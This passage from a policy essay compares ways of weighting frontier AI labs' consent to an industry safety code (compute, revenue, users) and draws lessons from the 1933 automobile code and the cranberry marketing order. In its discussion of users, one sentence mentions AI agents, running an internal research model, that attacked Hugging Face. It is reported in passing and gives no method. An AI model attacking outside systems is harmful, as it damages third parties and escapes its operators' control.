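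Under a rule that requires four of the five firms and two-thirds of compute, Google could block an agreement that all the others had signed if its share of compute were put at the top of the estimated range. On the median figures, the compute test adds nothing, so its main effect is the risk that a wrong estimate creates a veto.

Google could presumably give officials a better figure, but they would then depend on its bookkeeping. DeepMind would pass the veto point if it used about 66% of Google's running chips instead of 46%. Google could bring this about by moving work from another division into DeepMind, without adding any chips. Meta has similar freedom. It uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks, and Epoch AI estimates that its laboratory uses between 33% and 81% of the company's running chips. Even at 81%, Meta would have only 24% of the five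 firms' compute.

OpenAI comes very close to a veto under two different assumptions. At the top of its own range, it would be about 7,000 H100-equivalents short of one-third, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point. It would also come close if the count included the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which Epoch AI leaves out. On Epoch AI's high estimate, these chips could add about 25% to OpenAI's fleet, which would bring its share to 33.2%. An earlier Epoch AI essay, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), allowed for as much as 50%, which would give OpenAI 37% and a clear veto. There is a good case for leaving these chips out, because OpenAI does not control them and cannot switch them to research, but a statute would have to exclude them explicitly.

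The estimate of Anthropic's compute starts from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts against OpenAI's 1.9. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's, which implies a much smaller fleet. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. It also finds that Amazon's data centres alone probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, which fits the higher figure. Relying on a rival's figure is reasonable for research, but no company would accept a voting weight that its competitor had estimated.

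A lower threshold would make the result less sensitive to such errors. If approval required 60% of compute, a firm would need more than 40% to veto alone. Google DeepMind would need over three million H100-equivalents to reach that share if the others were at their medians. No single error within Epoch AI's ranges would create a sole veto. However, several combinations of three firms could then bind the other two.

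Laboratories' compute also changes faster than laws do. SpaceX has agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If only Colossus 1 moved to Anthropic and everything else stayed as it was in December 2025, Anthropic's share of compute would rise to 24.3% and SpaceXAI's would fall to 5.1%. With a two-thirds threshold, SpaceXAI's Banzhaf index would drop from 9.1% to 4.3%. Meta's would rise from 18.2% to 21.7% even though its compute stayed the same, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could then reach the threshold without Google DeepMind.

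All five fleets have probably grown a good deal since then. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026, and SpaceX planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure at about $900.9 billion. A consent rule would need a fixed counting date, which firms would know in advance.

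### Used or owned

Counting the chips each firm owns would be simpler in one respect, because officials could work from purchase records. But it would give almost no weight to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their chips. In its separate estimates of ownership, Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that provides them.

If officials weighted the five firms' votes by the compute each firm or its parent owns, Google would have about 63% of the vote, Meta 29% and SpaceX 8%, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost none. The SpaceX figure assumes that it owns as much compute as its laboratory used. Google alone could provide a majority or block a two-thirds vote, and OpenAI's consent would not change the result under either rule.

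Adding the cloud companies to the list would include the missing chips, but the cloud companies would cast the votes for them instead of the laboratories that use them. Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller provider, CoreWeave, supply most of OpenAI's compute, while Amazon and Google were Anthropic's main suppliers in 2025. Google would therefore cast votes for some of the chips that its competitor Anthropic uses to train models. The five largest owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, although that figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

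The laboratories' share of compute also depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The five laboratories used about 38% of them, or about half if new chips take longer to install than Epoch assumes. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, generate images or serve smaller companies. If a statute required signatories to account for two-thirds of "AI compute", all five frontier developers could sign without meeting the threshold.

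For a safety rule aimed at developers, compute used, though uncertain, is a better measure than compute owned. A rule that requires outside tests of new models imposes duties on the developer, and the chip owner's consent doesn't show that the developer can carry them out. Ownership also matters, because a company that owns chips can withdraw them and so has power over what the developers renting them build.

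### Revenue

Revenue should be easier to measure, since accountants check it. Anthropic published audited-style detail for the first time in its IPO prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an amended filing added $17 billion for the third quarter. That quarter's revenue was nearly four times the total for 2025, so a law that weighted votes by the previous year's revenue would have badly understated Anthropic's size.

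Companies growing this fast prefer to report a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 and $81 billion a month later. OpenAI's was close to $70 billion in late September, according to unnamed sources quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

These two figures are enough to test for vetoes without knowing exactly what the others earn. A firm can block a two-thirds rule if it has more than one-third of the total. If *a* is its revenue, *b* is the revenue of its main rival and *R* is everything the remaining three earn, the condition is

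*R* < 2*a* − *b*

With revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI and $71 billion for Anthropic, OpenAI can veto alone if the other three laboratories' combined AI revenue is below $69 billion, and Anthropic can if it is below $72 billion. Using Anthropic's October figure lowers OpenAI's limit to $59 billion. If the AI revenue that officials could count at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI totals less than that, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a veto, whereas neither has one when laboratories are counted by compute.

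The result for OpenAI is different when measured by actual revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion.

| Basis | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI has a veto if the others total less than | Anthropic has a veto if the others total less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
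| Run rates, end of September | $70 billion | $71 billion | $69 billion | $72 billion |
| OpenAI in September, Anthropic in October | $70 billion | $81 billion | $59 billion | $92 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four | $40 billion | $68 billion | $12 billion | $96 billion |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue agrees well with its run rate, but OpenAI's does not. OpenAI's run rate of $70 billion means sales of about $5.8 billion a month, more than half its revenue for the entire quarter. Rapid growth in September could explain part of the gap, and a broad definition of "recurring" revenue might explain more. Both OpenAI figures come from anonymous sources, so neither is a safe basis for a vote.

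Under a count by quarterly revenue, OpenAI would lose its veto if the other three together earned more than $3 billion a quarter from AI. Anthropic is to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for computing, or $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate. If officials counted that rent as AI revenue, SpaceX alone could exceed the threshold without selling access to any of its own models.

Revenue is also hard to compare because companies book it differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company's platform. Anthropic uses gross booking, recording the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. It also pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI used net booking for sales that Microsoft hosted. It recorded only its own $20 share and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI has received no share of those sales since a renegotiation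 in April 2026.

The difference is large enough to affect the count. Epoch AI estimates that roughly $1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, just over a fifth, came through cloud platforms. If that share still holds, recording only 20% of such sales would cut Anthropic's September run rate from $71 billion to about $58 billion. Its veto would then end when the other three earned $47 billion instead of $72 billion. A statute could prescribe one method for every laboratory, but that method would either overstate what Anthropic keeps or ignore much of what its customers spend.

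Google's and Meta's AI revenue is harder to measure because most of their AI earns money indirectly. Google places AI-written summaries above its search results and sells advertisements on the same page. Meta's AI chooses which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI notes that such systems are probably very lucrative but that the companies do not disclose figures. Officials could order them to disclose figures, but those figures would be a matter of opinion. If somebody searches for running shoes, reads the summary and clicks on an advertisement, there is no correct way to say how much of the advertiser's payment the summary earned.

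Counting the parents' whole revenue avoids the question but changes which pair of companies can block the rule. Epoch AI puts Meta's advertising business at over $200 billion a year and describes Google's as similar. If Google and Meta are each counted at $200 billion and OpenAI and Anthropic at their September run rates, with SpaceX left out, Google and Meta would each have 37% of the total, enough for either to block the rule alone under a two-thirds threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic would have 13% each.

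A veto matters only if its holder might use it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also says that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Such a company could easily agree to a rule on audits but refuse one that restricted its own automated research.

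Weighting votes by revenue also gives customers influence over the result. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them moved its business to OpenAI, Anthropic's voting weight would fall and OpenAI's would rise, even though neither company had become safer or more dangerous.

### Users

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers. They made up 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a total of about 1.18 billion. If consent required developers with two-thirds of all weekly users, OpenAI could block it alone unless the other four developers had more than 2.35 billion weekly users between them.

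A laboratory's share of users depends largely on how a user is defined. Google and Meta have tended to publish monthly totals for their assistants, which are larger than weekly totals for the same product. An assistant that 400 million people use every day and another 800 million open once a month would have 1.2 billion monthly users but about 590 million in an average week, since only around a quarter of the occasional users would open it that week. Comparing its monthly figure with ChatGPT's weekly one would double its weight relative to ChatGPT.

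Counting users over the same period would solve that problem but leave others. Many people use more than one assistant, so the five totals could add up to more than the number of people online. Counting only paying customers would exclude over nine-tenths of ChatGPT's users. A company that already runs a popular search engine or messaging service can gain users by adding a button for its assistant. If a person who reads an automatic summary above search results counts as a Gemini user, Google may have the most users.

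Anthropic would probably do badly in a count by users. It earns more than OpenAI, but most of its revenue comes from customers, many of them businesses, who pay by usage. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. A bank that uses Claude to answer its customers' questions could count as one user, as several thousand if its employees are counted, or as millions if its account holders are. Nobody can reliably count the users of open-weight models, because anyone can run a copy without telling the developer.

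### Choosing among the weights

| Weight | What it measures | Whom it favours | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per firm | How many companies accept the rule | SpaceXAI and Meta, the smallest by compute | Split a laboratory in two, or get a dependent company onto the list |
| Compute used | Capacity to train and run models | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Reassign a parent's chips, or time a rental around the counting date |
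| Compute owned | Control over the supply of chips | Google above all | Put data centres into joint ventures with outside investors |
| Revenue | Commercial success | Anthropic and OpenAI if only AI sales count, Google and Meta if everything does | Book cloud sales gross, or relabel advertising income |
| Users | The reach of present products | OpenAI and owners of popular apps | Add an assistant to an existing service, or report by the month |

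Compute used is the most promising measure for tracking risk, but much of it serves customers and does not create new capabilities. OpenAI split its compute about equally between the two in 2025, which leaves roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. Epoch AI has weaker evidence that Google DeepMind used around a million. The two leaders might therefore change places if officials counted only research compute, which is even harder to verify from outside. Danger also does not rise in proportion to the number of chips, since a laboratory with a tenth of the compute could still cause a catastrophe by itself.

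Even if officials could measure risk, weighting consent by it would give the most power to refuse to the firm that most needs regulating. Climate negotiators have accepted this problem because a treaty cannot bind a country that stays out, and an agreement without the largest polluters would cover too little. Extension can bind firms that stay out, so a government can cover the riskiest models without the riskiest firm's signature.

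Cost of compliance is a better reason for weighting, since signatures are useful mainly as evidence that firms can operate under the rule. The right weighting therefore depends on the rule. Audits are hardest for a small laboratory to afford, so the smallest signatory's consent is the most informative. If SpaceXAI can afford them, OpenAI probably can too. That favours one vote per firm, or even a requirement that at least one of the smaller firms agree. The case for weighting by compute is much stronger for a cap on training compute, which would most restrict the firms that use the most.

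Revenue is a poor guide to how well a company could absorb the cost of a delayed release. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, while Anthropic lost $567 million on $17 billion.

User numbers are the closest measure of the public's exposure to harm, but only for harms that reach people through a product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mostly running an internal research model that had no public users. A billion people who use ChatGPT have also not authorised OpenAI to vote on safety rules for them. If their exposure matters, they or their government should have a say, and giving the company that exposes them a larger vote is a strange substitute.

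For a rule on testing and audits, the most defensible approach is therefore to give each firm one vote and require four of the five votes. No single firm can then block the rule, and the result does not depend on disputed estimates. Compute is more useful for deciding which firms to include, because an error in estimating a firm's compute then matters only if the firm is near the threshold. If votes were weighted by compute, the same error would change every firm's share.

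## The 1933 automobile code and Ford's refusal to sign

In 1933 three companies sold nine out of ten new American cars. One of them, Ford, refused to sign a code of wages and hours that the rest of the industry had accepted, but the government made the code binding on the whole industry. The law required the consenting firms to be representative but did not specify what share of the industry they had to make up.

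### Two findings and no number

Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933 to raise wages and employment during the Depression, largely by letting each trade write its own rules. Section 3(a) of the act (U.S. Congress, *An Act To encourage national industrial recovery*, 1933) let a trade association submit a "code of fair competition" to the President, who could approve it if he made two findings.

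The first requirement was that the association be "truly representative" of the trade and impose "no inequitable restrictions on admission to membership". The second was that the code serve the purposes of the Act, not be designed to promote monopolies or to eliminate or oppress small enterprises, and not discriminate against small enterprises in operation. Businesses at other stages of production had a right to a hearing if the code affected them, and the President could add conditions to protect consumers, competitors or employees.

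Approval made the code the legal standard for everyone in the trade. Violating it was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $500 per offence, with each day counted as a separate offence. Federal courts could also order violators to stop. Firms that complied were exempt from the antitrust laws, so they did not face the cartel charge that AI companies now face.

The Act set no percentage, although section 6(b) would have allowed the President to set one by regulation. An industry could not avoid a code by withholding its consent, because if the President had not already approved one, section 3(d) let him impose one after a hearing. Every code also had to include section 7(a), which guaranteed workers the right to organise and bargain collectively.

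### How the Chamber reached a code without Ford

The carmakers' association was the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce. According to an article in Utah Digital Newspapers, Ford was only a nominal member, through its luxury subsidiary Lincoln, and took no part in running the Chamber. Ford stayed away by choice, so it had little basis for complaint under the open-membership condition.

The other makers were unenthusiastic. Herman Moekle of Ford reported that the first meeting of the Chamber's code committee, in June 1933, showed "a strong sentiment" for filing no code at all, if that was possible (quoted in Fine, 1958, *The Ford Motor Company and the N.R.A*). In late July General Hugh Johnson, head of the National Recovery Administration (NRA), which supervised the codes, flew to Detroit and met a deadlocked board of directors. He left two hours later with a code, according to TIME's *Sock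 on the Nose*. President Roosevelt signed it in August. It covered about 300,000 factory workers, according to TIME's *Motor Code*.

In return, the manufacturers got a "merit clause" in their code, which let employers choose and promote workers on individual merit. The companies hoped it would weaken the guarantee of union rights. No other industry obtained such a clause. The government soon regretted it, but accepted it again when the code came up for renewal. The government could hardly have described an association without General Motors as representative, and the clause was probably one of the concessions that won the company's consent.

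TIME's *Rugged Individualism v. Robust Collectivism* describes Henry Ford's two main objections. He feared that the collective bargaining clause would unionise his factories, and he did not want the Chamber, which his competitors ran, to inspect his books and learn his trade secrets. The first objection was to the law itself, since any code would have contained that clause. The second was more specific to extension, and officials could have met it by collecting the figures themselves.

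### Ninety-two percent of firms, eighty percent of cars

TIME's *Cock of 1933* gives approximate shares of passenger-car sales for that year and for 1929, the last year before the slump.

| Company | Share of sales, 1929 | Share of sales, 1933 | Sole veto in 1933 if the threshold is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 40.0% | 44.6% | 55.4% |
| Chrysler | 8.9% | 25.3% | 74.7% |
| Ford | 33.7% | 20.4% | 79.6% |
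| All others | 17.4% | 9.7% | (several firms) |

TIME's *Happiness & Kings* (1935) names ten automakers "with any appreciable volume" besides the big three, or 13 in all. United Press' *Ford Retains His Belief In Rugged Individualism* (1934) describes Ford as the only major manufacturer that refused to sign the code. If all the others on TIME's list consented, 12 of the 13 firms supported the code.

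| What officials might have counted | Ford's share | Consent without Ford |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 firms | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| The big three only | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Cars sold in 1933 | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| Cars produced in June 1933 | 22% | 78% |
| Cars sold in 1929 | 33.7% | 66.3% |

The June figures come from TIME's *Motor Business*, which reports 195,000 cars from members of the Chamber and an estimated 55,000 from Ford.

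Consent was almost 13 percentage points higher when counted by firm than when weighted by cars sold in 1933. Under an 80% threshold, the code would have passed easily by number of firms and failed by less than half a point by sales. The choice of year could matter as much as the choice of weight. Under a two-thirds rule based on sales, Ford alone could have blocked the code on the 1929 figures, by less than half a point, but not on the 1933 figures. Roosevelt signed the code in August, when nobody yet knew the full-year sales for 1933, so an official applying a fixed percentage would have had to use an older year or a few months' figures.

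Counting firms equally would also have given the small makers great influence. The ten independents made up 77% of the firms on the list but sold less than a tenth of the cars. General Motors and Chrysler together made up 15% of the firms and had almost 70% of sales.

The number of workers might have been the fairest weight for a code about wages and hours. *National Recovery*, a September 1933 report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, mentions 40,000 employees at Ford's Detroit plant, about 13% of the workers the code covered. That understates Ford's share, because the company had other plants, but it suggests that a count of workers would have fallen between the other two.

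### Bound without signing

Ford answered Johnson's attacks in October with a public statement, quoted in TIME's *Ford Is Out*: "Signing a code is not in the law." That was correct, but the company was not exempt, because Section 3(b) applied an approved code to the whole trade. Johnson had said in September that Ford would be violating the code if he refused to meet his workers' representatives. The one concession to non-signers was a July 1933 executive order, covered in a National Recovery Administration review, on exemptions for firms that had taken no part in establishing a code.

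In practice, Ford followed much of the code. It paid 50 cents an hour where the code required 43. These were presumably minimum rates, because average earnings were higher. But Fine reports that workers at the Rouge, Ford's main plant, earned an average of 59.5 cents an hour in September 1933, about 9% less than the industry average of 65.6 cents.

The code also limited the average working week to 35 hours, and Ford's men were working 40. In November the company announced that it would lay them off in shifts, a week at a time, to bring the average down. It said it was doing this to comply with the new law. Johnson thought Ford was simply responding to the winter drop in demand, and Fine agrees with him.

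Ford's record on collective bargaining was much worse. After a labour dispute began at its plant in Chester, Pennsylvania, in September 1933, the company shut the plant and sent the workers termination notices. The president of the union local still did not have his job back in February 1934. At Edgewater, New Jersey, a worker swore that a foreman had threatened to dismiss anyone who went to the first union meeting. Ford did negotiate with strikers there, and the press reported that Senator Robert Wagner of the National Labor Board took the company's written reply as evidence of bargaining. The NRA held a hearing in Chester in March 1934, but the government never took Ford to court.

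The fine would not have threatened Ford much. One continuous violation would have cost at most $182,500 a year, and Johnson himself called Ford a "billion-dollar concern". A court order to bargain would have been more serious, but to get one the government would have had to prove its case and risk a ruling on whether the codes were constitutional.

### The truck contracts

Johnson turned to government purchasing instead. An order by Roosevelt (1933) on 10 August had already set terms for federal supply contracts under the Act, and Ford stopped bidding directly, but its dealers continued to bid. In October the Civilian Conservation Corps, a federal employment programme, wanted about 1,500 light trucks. A Washington Ford dealer offered them for $169,000 less than the next bidder, or more than $110 less per truck.

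Johnson declared Ford ineligible. The dealer had accepted the NRA's rules, but in Johnson's view a company of Ford's size could not "hide behind a $10,000 dealer". He also announced he would exchange his official Lincoln for a Cadillac. Pennsylvania, Maine and Tennessee said they would not buy Ford cars either.

The decision was up to the Comptroller General, John McCarl, rather than Johnson. McCarl ruled on whether federal spending was lawful, and in November he insisted that the contract go to the lowest responsible bidder. TIME's *Eagle Balked* reports that officials then moved 700 of the trucks to the War Department. The dealer complained that somebody there was rewriting the specifications to exclude Fords, and the trucks went back to the Corps. Johnson then conceded that Ford had complied with the code apart from technicalities he considered "immaterial", but argued that the dealer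 was "probably" breaking a separate code for car retailers by selling below the list price. McCarl replied that this was a question for the courts. The Corps needed trucks quickly and bought 818 from the dealer, but officials continued to hold up other orders.

The rules changed in Johnson's favor the following spring. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 6646* (1934) applied all provisions of the approved codes to government contracts. In April McCarl ruled that bidders must supply certificates of compliance, according to Papers Past's *Mr. Ford and N.R.A*. Ford now had to certify that he was obeying the law, whereas previously the government had to show that he was breaking it before it could exclude him.

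Ford refused to sign, saying that it would mean waiving his constitutional rights and accepting Johnson as "both judge and jury". At the end of June Johnson announced that he had received an unsigned letter, apparently from the company, promising to comply. Papers Past's *Ford Yields to N.R.A* reported that dealers were pressing Ford because they were losing government business. The headline was premature, as Ford still would not sign a certificate even after Johnson had left the NRA.

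The boycott was also incomplete. A former employee of Ford's Washington sales office, whose statement Fine cites, said that the same dealer sold the federal government 828 vehicles in 1933, 1,518 in 1934 and 3,833 in 1935. Based on TIME's figures, Ford sold about 400,000 cars in 1933, so federal orders were a very small part of its business. Losing them hurt some dealers but gave the company little reason to sign the code.

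### Schechter Poultry and private lawmaking

The Supreme Court ended the codes on 27 May 1935, about three weeks before the Act was due to expire. The case, *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, concerned a Brooklyn slaughterhouse business convicted under the Live Poultry Code for the New York area. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, this code rested on section 3 of the Act, as the automobile code did.

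The government defended the codes partly as cooperation among businesses that understood their own problems. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the Court, answered that the codes were laws because they bound firms equally, whether or not the firms had agreed to them. He wrote that Congress could not give trade associations legislative power just because their members knew the industry, and called such a delegation "unknown to our law".

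Congress had required the President's approval, but the Court held that this did not solve the problem, because the Act gave him almost no guidance on what a code should contain. The Act did not define fair competition. Its requirement that an association be truly representative restricted only who could propose a code. The ban on promoting monopolies or oppressing small firms still left the President free to approve or reject nearly anything else. The Court separately ruled that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not reach the slaughterhouse's local sales.

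A numerical threshold would not have answered the objection. Congress included one in a coal law later in 1935, which let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum hours for every mine. The Court struck that down too, in *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), and objected especially to giving some producers power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. A legislature that wants to extend an industry's safety code therefore has to say what the code must achieve and give a public agency real authority to change or reject it, even if most of the industry has agreed to the code.

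### What the missing number was worth

The vague test let Roosevelt approve the automobile code without deciding whether to count firms, cars or workers. The NRA dealt with hundreds of trades, many of them scattered and without reliable statistics, so a single required percentage would have caused many disputes. It might also have accidentally given a large company a veto, as an 80% rule based on sales would have done for Ford.

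This left carmakers unable to work out their positions in advance. General Motors could guess that officials needed it, and Ford could hope the same about itself, but neither could point to a rule. If Ford had argued in court that an association missing a fifth of the industry was not truly representative, a judge would have had no standard for testing the claim. The uncertainty may also help explain why Johnson worked so hard to get a signature that the law did not require.

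Congress could have had most of the certainty without losing the flexibility, at least for the car industry. A test requiring more than half of the firms and more than half of the cars sold would have approved the same code by a wide margin on either year's figures. No company could have blocked it alone, since even General Motors sold less than half of the cars.

Suppose a frontier developer with about a fifth of the five laboratories' compute, roughly Anthropic's present share, refused a safety code that the other four had signed. Under a test like the one used in 1933, one official could find the four representative and another could find the opposite on the same facts, and the developer would probably challenge the finding or the law. A rule requiring a stated majority of both firms and compute would settle the question of consent but would not secure compliance. The developer might run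 the required tests, as Ford paid the required wages, and still refuse to open its models to evaluators chosen by its rivals. Excluding it from government contracts would put little pressure on a company that sells mostly to private customers, and departments that wanted its models would look for ways around the ban. The law would need penalties large enough to matter to a company of that size, and inspectors who did not work for its competitors.

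## The cranberry marketing order and a cooperative with most of the crop

Ocean Spray, a cooperative owned by its growers, handles about 70% of the US cranberry crop, according to the chairman of the Oregon Cranberry Growers Association, quoted in Capital Press (2023). By comparison, Ford sold about a fifth of America's cars in 1933. A federal marketing order bound Ocean Spray and its competitors from 1962 until July 2024.

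The order, part 929 of title 7 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covered ten states. It funded research and advertising with a charge on every barrel, and it could limit how much fruit reached the market. A committee made up mainly of growers proposed the limits, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) decided whether to impose them. The duties applied to handlers, the companies that pack or process the berries. In 2018 there were about 65 handlers and 1,100 growers. The limits were meant to raise growers' prices, so the order was more like a cartel than a safety rule. Even so, Congress had to decide how much weight to give the largest member's consent.

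### Who had to agree

Section 608c of title 7 of the U.S. Code governs marketing orders for milk, fruit and many other farm products. In the simplest case, handlers of at least half the volume sign an agreement, and the Secretary of Agriculture issues an order on the same terms that also binds the handlers who did not sign. If too few handlers sign, the Secretary can still issue an order after finding that the others' refusal frustrates the purpose of the law and that an order is the only practical way to help the growers.

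On either route, the growers have to approve. Approval takes either two-thirds of the growers who vote or voters who grew two-thirds of the volume produced by everyone voting. This test is still in use. USDA applied it in January 2026 to amendments to the order for California raisins (USDA, 2026).

To cover cranberries for canning or freezing, the order also needed approval from processors that had canned or frozen more than 50% of the volume. The Secretary's power to overrule reluctant handlers does not remove this condition. The condition mattered a good deal because only about 3% of cranberry sales were fresh fruit. Processors supplied their own voting weights by certifying on USDA's ballot form how many barrels they had canned, frozen or dehydrated.

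Ending an order is harder than starting one. The Secretary must end it if a majority of growers want that, but only if those growers also produced more than half of the volume. The Secretary can also end an order without a vote, after finding that it no longer serves the law's purpose.

### One large member and 33 small ones

Suppose an industry has one member with 67% of the volume and 33 small members with 1% each. All 34 vote.

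| Rule | What the large member can do alone | What the small members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of members or two-thirds of volume | Carry the vote, but not block it | Carry the vote without the large member, if at least 23 of them agree |
| Two-thirds of members and two-thirds of volume | Block the vote, but not carry it | Block the vote, if at least 12 of them refuse |
| More than half of volume | Carry the vote or block it | Nothing |

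Under the either-measure rule, nobody has a veto, because the large member wins on volume and the small members can win on numbers. The both-measures rule gives the large member a sole veto, but it also needs the votes of 22 small members to pass a proposal. The processor test has only one measure, so a member with more than half of it decides every vote.

With a two-thirds threshold, a member can block a vote alone once it has more than a third of the weight, but it needs two-thirds to carry one alone. With a simple majority, the gap between those shares disappears, and a member that grows from 49% to 51% no longer needs allies to carry a vote.

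An order for processed cranberries had to pass both the growers' test and the processors' test. A cooperative with 67% of the volume in each could have satisfied both with its own votes alone, and it could have blocked any order it opposed. The Secretary would still have had to hold a hearing and find that the order served the purpose of the law.

### Counting a cooperative as its members

The table counts the large member as one voter, but by law the Secretary must treat a cooperative's approval or disapproval as that of all its members, and of growers who merely have a contract with it. The cooperative's vote therefore counts for the number of growers it represents as well as the volume of their crop.

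This undermines the protection that counting growers by number gives to small growers. If more than a third of the growers belong to the cooperative, the independents cannot reach two-thirds by number, so the cooperative can block under the either-measure rule too. If two-thirds of the growers belong to it, it can also win a vote under the both-measures rule.

Low turnout makes the effect stronger. Suppose a cooperative has 500 of 1,000 growers, and 40% of growers on each side return a ballot. If everyone votes individually, its members cast 200 of the 400 votes. If the cooperative votes for all its members, it casts 500 votes against the independents' 200, or 71% of the total, which is enough to pass an order on the count of growers alone.

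The rule is defensible, since members elect the people who run a cooperative and a farmer with a few acres may prefer to leave such questions to them. But if a member disagrees with the board, the vote does not record his dissent, and his barrels are counted towards the view he opposes.

### Six seats each and a swing seat

The committee recommended the yearly limits on sales, and growers did not vote on them, so the independents' influence depended on who sat on the committee. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishment and membership* gave the major cooperative six seats and the other growers six, spread over four districts, with one more member at large. The committee also had a public member.

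The Federal Register (2003) describes the thirteenth growers' seat as a "swing" position, which went to whichever group handled more than half of the volume. If seats had been allocated by volume, a cooperative with 70% of the crop would have had nine of the 13. It had seven, which was half of the 14-member committee, including the public member. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also barred each group's alternates from sitting in for the other group, so the cooperative could not gain a vote when an independent member was absent.

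In practice, the groups overlapped. Some growers, including the chairman of the Oregon association, sold part of their crop to Ocean Spray and part elsewhere. Such a grower has an interest in both groups, whichever seat he fills.

### The limit on the 2017 crop

By 2017 handlers had about 9.7 million barrels in storage, slightly more than a year's sales. Some growers' prices had fallen from $30 a barrel in 2011 to $10 in 2016, while a barrel cost about $35 to produce. The committee recommended holding back 15% of the 2017 crop. As USDA's *Cranberries Grown in States of Massachusetts, et al* (2018) explains, a handler that took in a million barrels could sell 850,000 freely. It had to send the other 150,000 to outlets that did not compete with normal sales, such as charities or most foreign countries. It could meet half of this requirement with products such as juice concentrate.

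Bad weather then shrank the crop. In January 2018 the committee voted 12 to 1, with one abstention, to ask for a limit of 5% instead. Since the cooperative had at most seven seats, at least five of the 12 votes came from outside it. USDA refused and kept the limit at 15%, which it calculated would take about 1.1 million barrels off the market, compared with about 366,000 at 5%. The industry's consent gave USDA a proposal to work from, but USDA could still overrule a nearly unanimous committee.

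The public comments were less united than the committee. USDA received 174.

| Position on the limit | All comments | Without the 101 from the cooperative's growers |
|---|---|---|
| In favour, with or without changes | 136 (78%) | 35 (48%) |
| Opposed | 37 (21%) | 37 (51%) |
| Neutral | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

USDA identified 101 of the favourable comments as coming from growers affiliated with the major cooperative, Ocean Spray. Without those comments, the large majority in favour becomes an even split. Commenters are not a random sample, but an official who only counted comments would mostly have learned what Ocean Spray's growers wanted.

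Five commenters complained that USDA's change to an exemption would hurt midsize handlers. The committee had wanted to exempt every handler's first 125,000 barrels. USDA instead exempted only handlers that processed less than 125,000 barrels in total and those that would have no unsold stock at the end of the year. The Cranberry Marketing Committee's *Jan 17 2018 Special Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the committee never asked for the exemption for handlers without stock. The size limit exempted nearly 88% of handlers, who together had less than 10% of the volume. But a handler just above the limit, with 130,000 barrels and some stock left over, would have had to hold back 19,500 barrels, compared with 750 under the committee's version.

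A second rule with the same title, USDA's *Cranberries Grown in States of Massachusetts, et al* (2018), set a tighter limit, under which handlers could accept from each grower only 75% of that grower's past sales. Of 24 comments, 12 supported the limit but wanted changes and 11 opposed it. Six commenters said it would harm independent growers, and another said the proposal had come from the major cooperative. USDA answered that the committee had recommended the limit in open meetings and that the percentage was the same for everybody.

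That answer is only partly convincing. An equal percentage can still burden a grower more if the buyer could have sold the whole crop, which is why the exemption for handlers without stock was important. Limits based on past sales also tend to preserve everyone's place in the market. Another commenter asked why Canadian fruit was not subject to the limit. Gale Turner, an Oregon grower who sold both to Ocean Spray and independently, made the same complaint to Capital Press and pointed out that some of the unrestricted Canadians were Ocean Spray members.

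### How the cooperative's growers ended the order

Growers voted every four years on whether to keep the order. The Packer's *Cranberry growers vote in favor of continue marketing order* reported that in one earlier referendum, 79% of the voters, with 82% of the volume, wanted to continue it. In June 2023, only 26.5% of the voters, with 20.1% of the volume, supported the order, when half on either measure would have been enough to keep it (USDA, 2023).

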